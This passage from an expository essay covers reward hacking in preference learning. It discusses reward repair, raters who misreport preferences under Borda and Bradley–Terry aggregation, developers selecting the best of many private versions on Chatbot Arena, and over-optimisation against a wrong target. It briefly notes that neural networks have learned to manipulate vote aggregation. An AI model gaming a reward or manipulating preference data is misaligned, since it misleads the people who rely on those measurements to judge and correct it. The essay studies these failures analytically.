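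A developer can also collect new comparisons of the behaviour that optimisation produces. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* compares the behaviour of a trusted policy with that of a policy optimised for the current reward, then corrects the reward and repeats. It bounds the total regret over all rounds, assuming that the reward is linear, that both policies could still be optimal given the data so far, and that comparing them is nearly as informative as any available comparison.

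### Raters who misreport

People can also respond to a learned ranking by changing the data behind it. As the seven ballots showed, the Borda count can reward voters who misreport their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters therefore have the same incentive when developers fit a Bradley–Terry model to their pooled comparisons.

The profile of five voters and three colours could be the result of such a lie. Suppose the two minority voters honestly rank red, blue, green, and the other three rank blue, red, green. The Borda scores are 8 for blue, 7 for red and 0 for green, so blue wins. If the two minority voters claim to prefer green to blue, the scores become 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green. This is the earlier profile, in which the Bradley–Terry loss puts red first. The comparisons are the same whether the two voters really prefer green to blue or are lying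 to help red, so more data from the same raters would not distinguish the two cases.

The majority can respond by misreporting its preferences too. If two of its three members claim to prefer green to red, blue wins again by 6 to 5, with green at 4. If all three do so, green overtakes red, even though green is every voter's true last choice.

In a large dataset, one rater has little influence, but an organised group can change the ranking. Suppose 5% of raters honestly prefer a response in half of its comparisons. If they always vote against it instead, its overall win rate falls by 2.5 percentage points, enough to reverse any smaller lead. They would have to know which response to vote against, and many paid raters have no stake in the result. Still, neural networks have learned to manipulate the Borda count to their advantage with only limited information about the other votes.

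### Choosing the best of 27 models

Developers of language models have stronger incentives than most raters to influence public rankings, because the rankings affect their reputation and sales. On Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, users see two anonymous responses to their prompt and judge which is better. The site then ranks the models by Bradley–Terry scores.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. This is best-of-n selection with whole models as the candidates and the leaderboard as the proxy.

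To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlap in both pairs, so these results show how much a rank can depend on luck but do not measure the advantage precisely. The simulations do not settle the size of the advantage either, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

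If the margins of about 20 points are 95% intervals, the standard error of a score is about 10 points. The best of 27 identical models would then score roughly 20 points too high on average, by luck alone. On the usual Elo scale, that raises its predicted win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 53%. New votes after release would correct this error if the earlier votes no longer counted. Any larger gain has to come from versions that Arena voters actually prefer.

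A version can please Arena voters without being better at other tasks. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but they found little benefit on other tasks. Access to Arena data was very uneven. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

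The Arena also stopped, or nearly stopped, showing users 205 of the 243 models, often without announcing it. When two models have not been compared directly, Bradley–Terry scores can compare them only through a chain of shared opponents, and removing models weakens that chain.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of these models appeared less often than its rivals. They recommend that the Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for instance to three.

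### Wrong scores and wrong rules

In the gold-model experiments, a single model labels every comparison, so there are no disagreements between raters to aggregate. The gap between proxy and gold scores therefore comes from errors in the learned scores, which better data or a larger proxy can reduce. When many people supply the labels, the scores can fit the data as well as possible and still lead to a bad result, because the loss combines the raters' preferences by the wrong rule.

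Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of the students have high incomes and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The reward model learns this preference correctly, and training then makes the chatbot mention the grants less often. This helps most students slightly but harms the others a great deal. Collecting more comparisons from the same students would not change the result.

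The five colour voters show how such harm grows with optimisation. Take the exact Bradley–Terry scores, which put red 0.305 above blue and blue 1.241 above green, and a language model that initially names each colour a third of the time. Training with a KL penalty multiplies the probabilities by e^(βr) and rescales them:

| β | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
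| 5 | 82% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 95% | 5% | under 0.1% |

Blue, the Condorcet winner, gains probability at first because training removes green, then loses almost all of it. The curve looks like over-optimisation against a noisy proxy, although these scores contain no sampling error.

More data would make the wrong option, red, more likely to win. If a randomly chosen voter makes each judgement, the fitted scores put red above blue 66% of the time with ten judgements per pair and about 96% of the time with 100. With 1,000, it is practically certain. To make blue win, the developer has to change the loss, or change which pairs the raters compare and so change the rule that the loss implements.

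*Fidelity Regret* (2026) directly tests the effect of a wrong target in engineering design. Language models proposed designs and received a proxy score, and the experiment measured how far the chosen designs fell short under more trusted references. With more optimisation, the shortfall rose from 0.558 to 0.674 for a reference that the proxy score misrepresents. It fell from 0.313 to 0.199 for a reference where an exact calculation had found no conflict with the score. The selection procedure was the same in both cases, so optimisation was harmful only when the target was wrong.

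*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) makes the same distinction, separating errors in reaching an objective, which come from limited models, data and computation, from errors in the objective itself. It argues that developers cannot know in advance where further optimisation becomes harmful, and should therefore accept a fixed limit on it. The successful forecast by Gao and colleagues shows that prediction is sometimes possible, but they could measure the gold score, whereas a developer has only a limited number of human judgements. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends combining limits on optimisation with repairs to the reward, since a limit alone does not fix an unreliable reward.

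None of these results measures how often a system breaks an axiom as optimisation increases. The closest evidence comes from the learned auctions, but the stronger searches there did not change the auctions, so they revealed violations that already existed.

A developer could extend the direct test of unanimity described earlier by running best-of-n with increasing n and counting how often a draw contains a candidate that every rater prefers to the chosen response. Larger draws contain more candidates that could beat the chosen response unanimously, so the count would need to be compared with the count for responses picked at random from the same draws. Repeating the experiment with more comparisons per pair would show which violations come from errors in the scores and which remain because of the loss or the model class.
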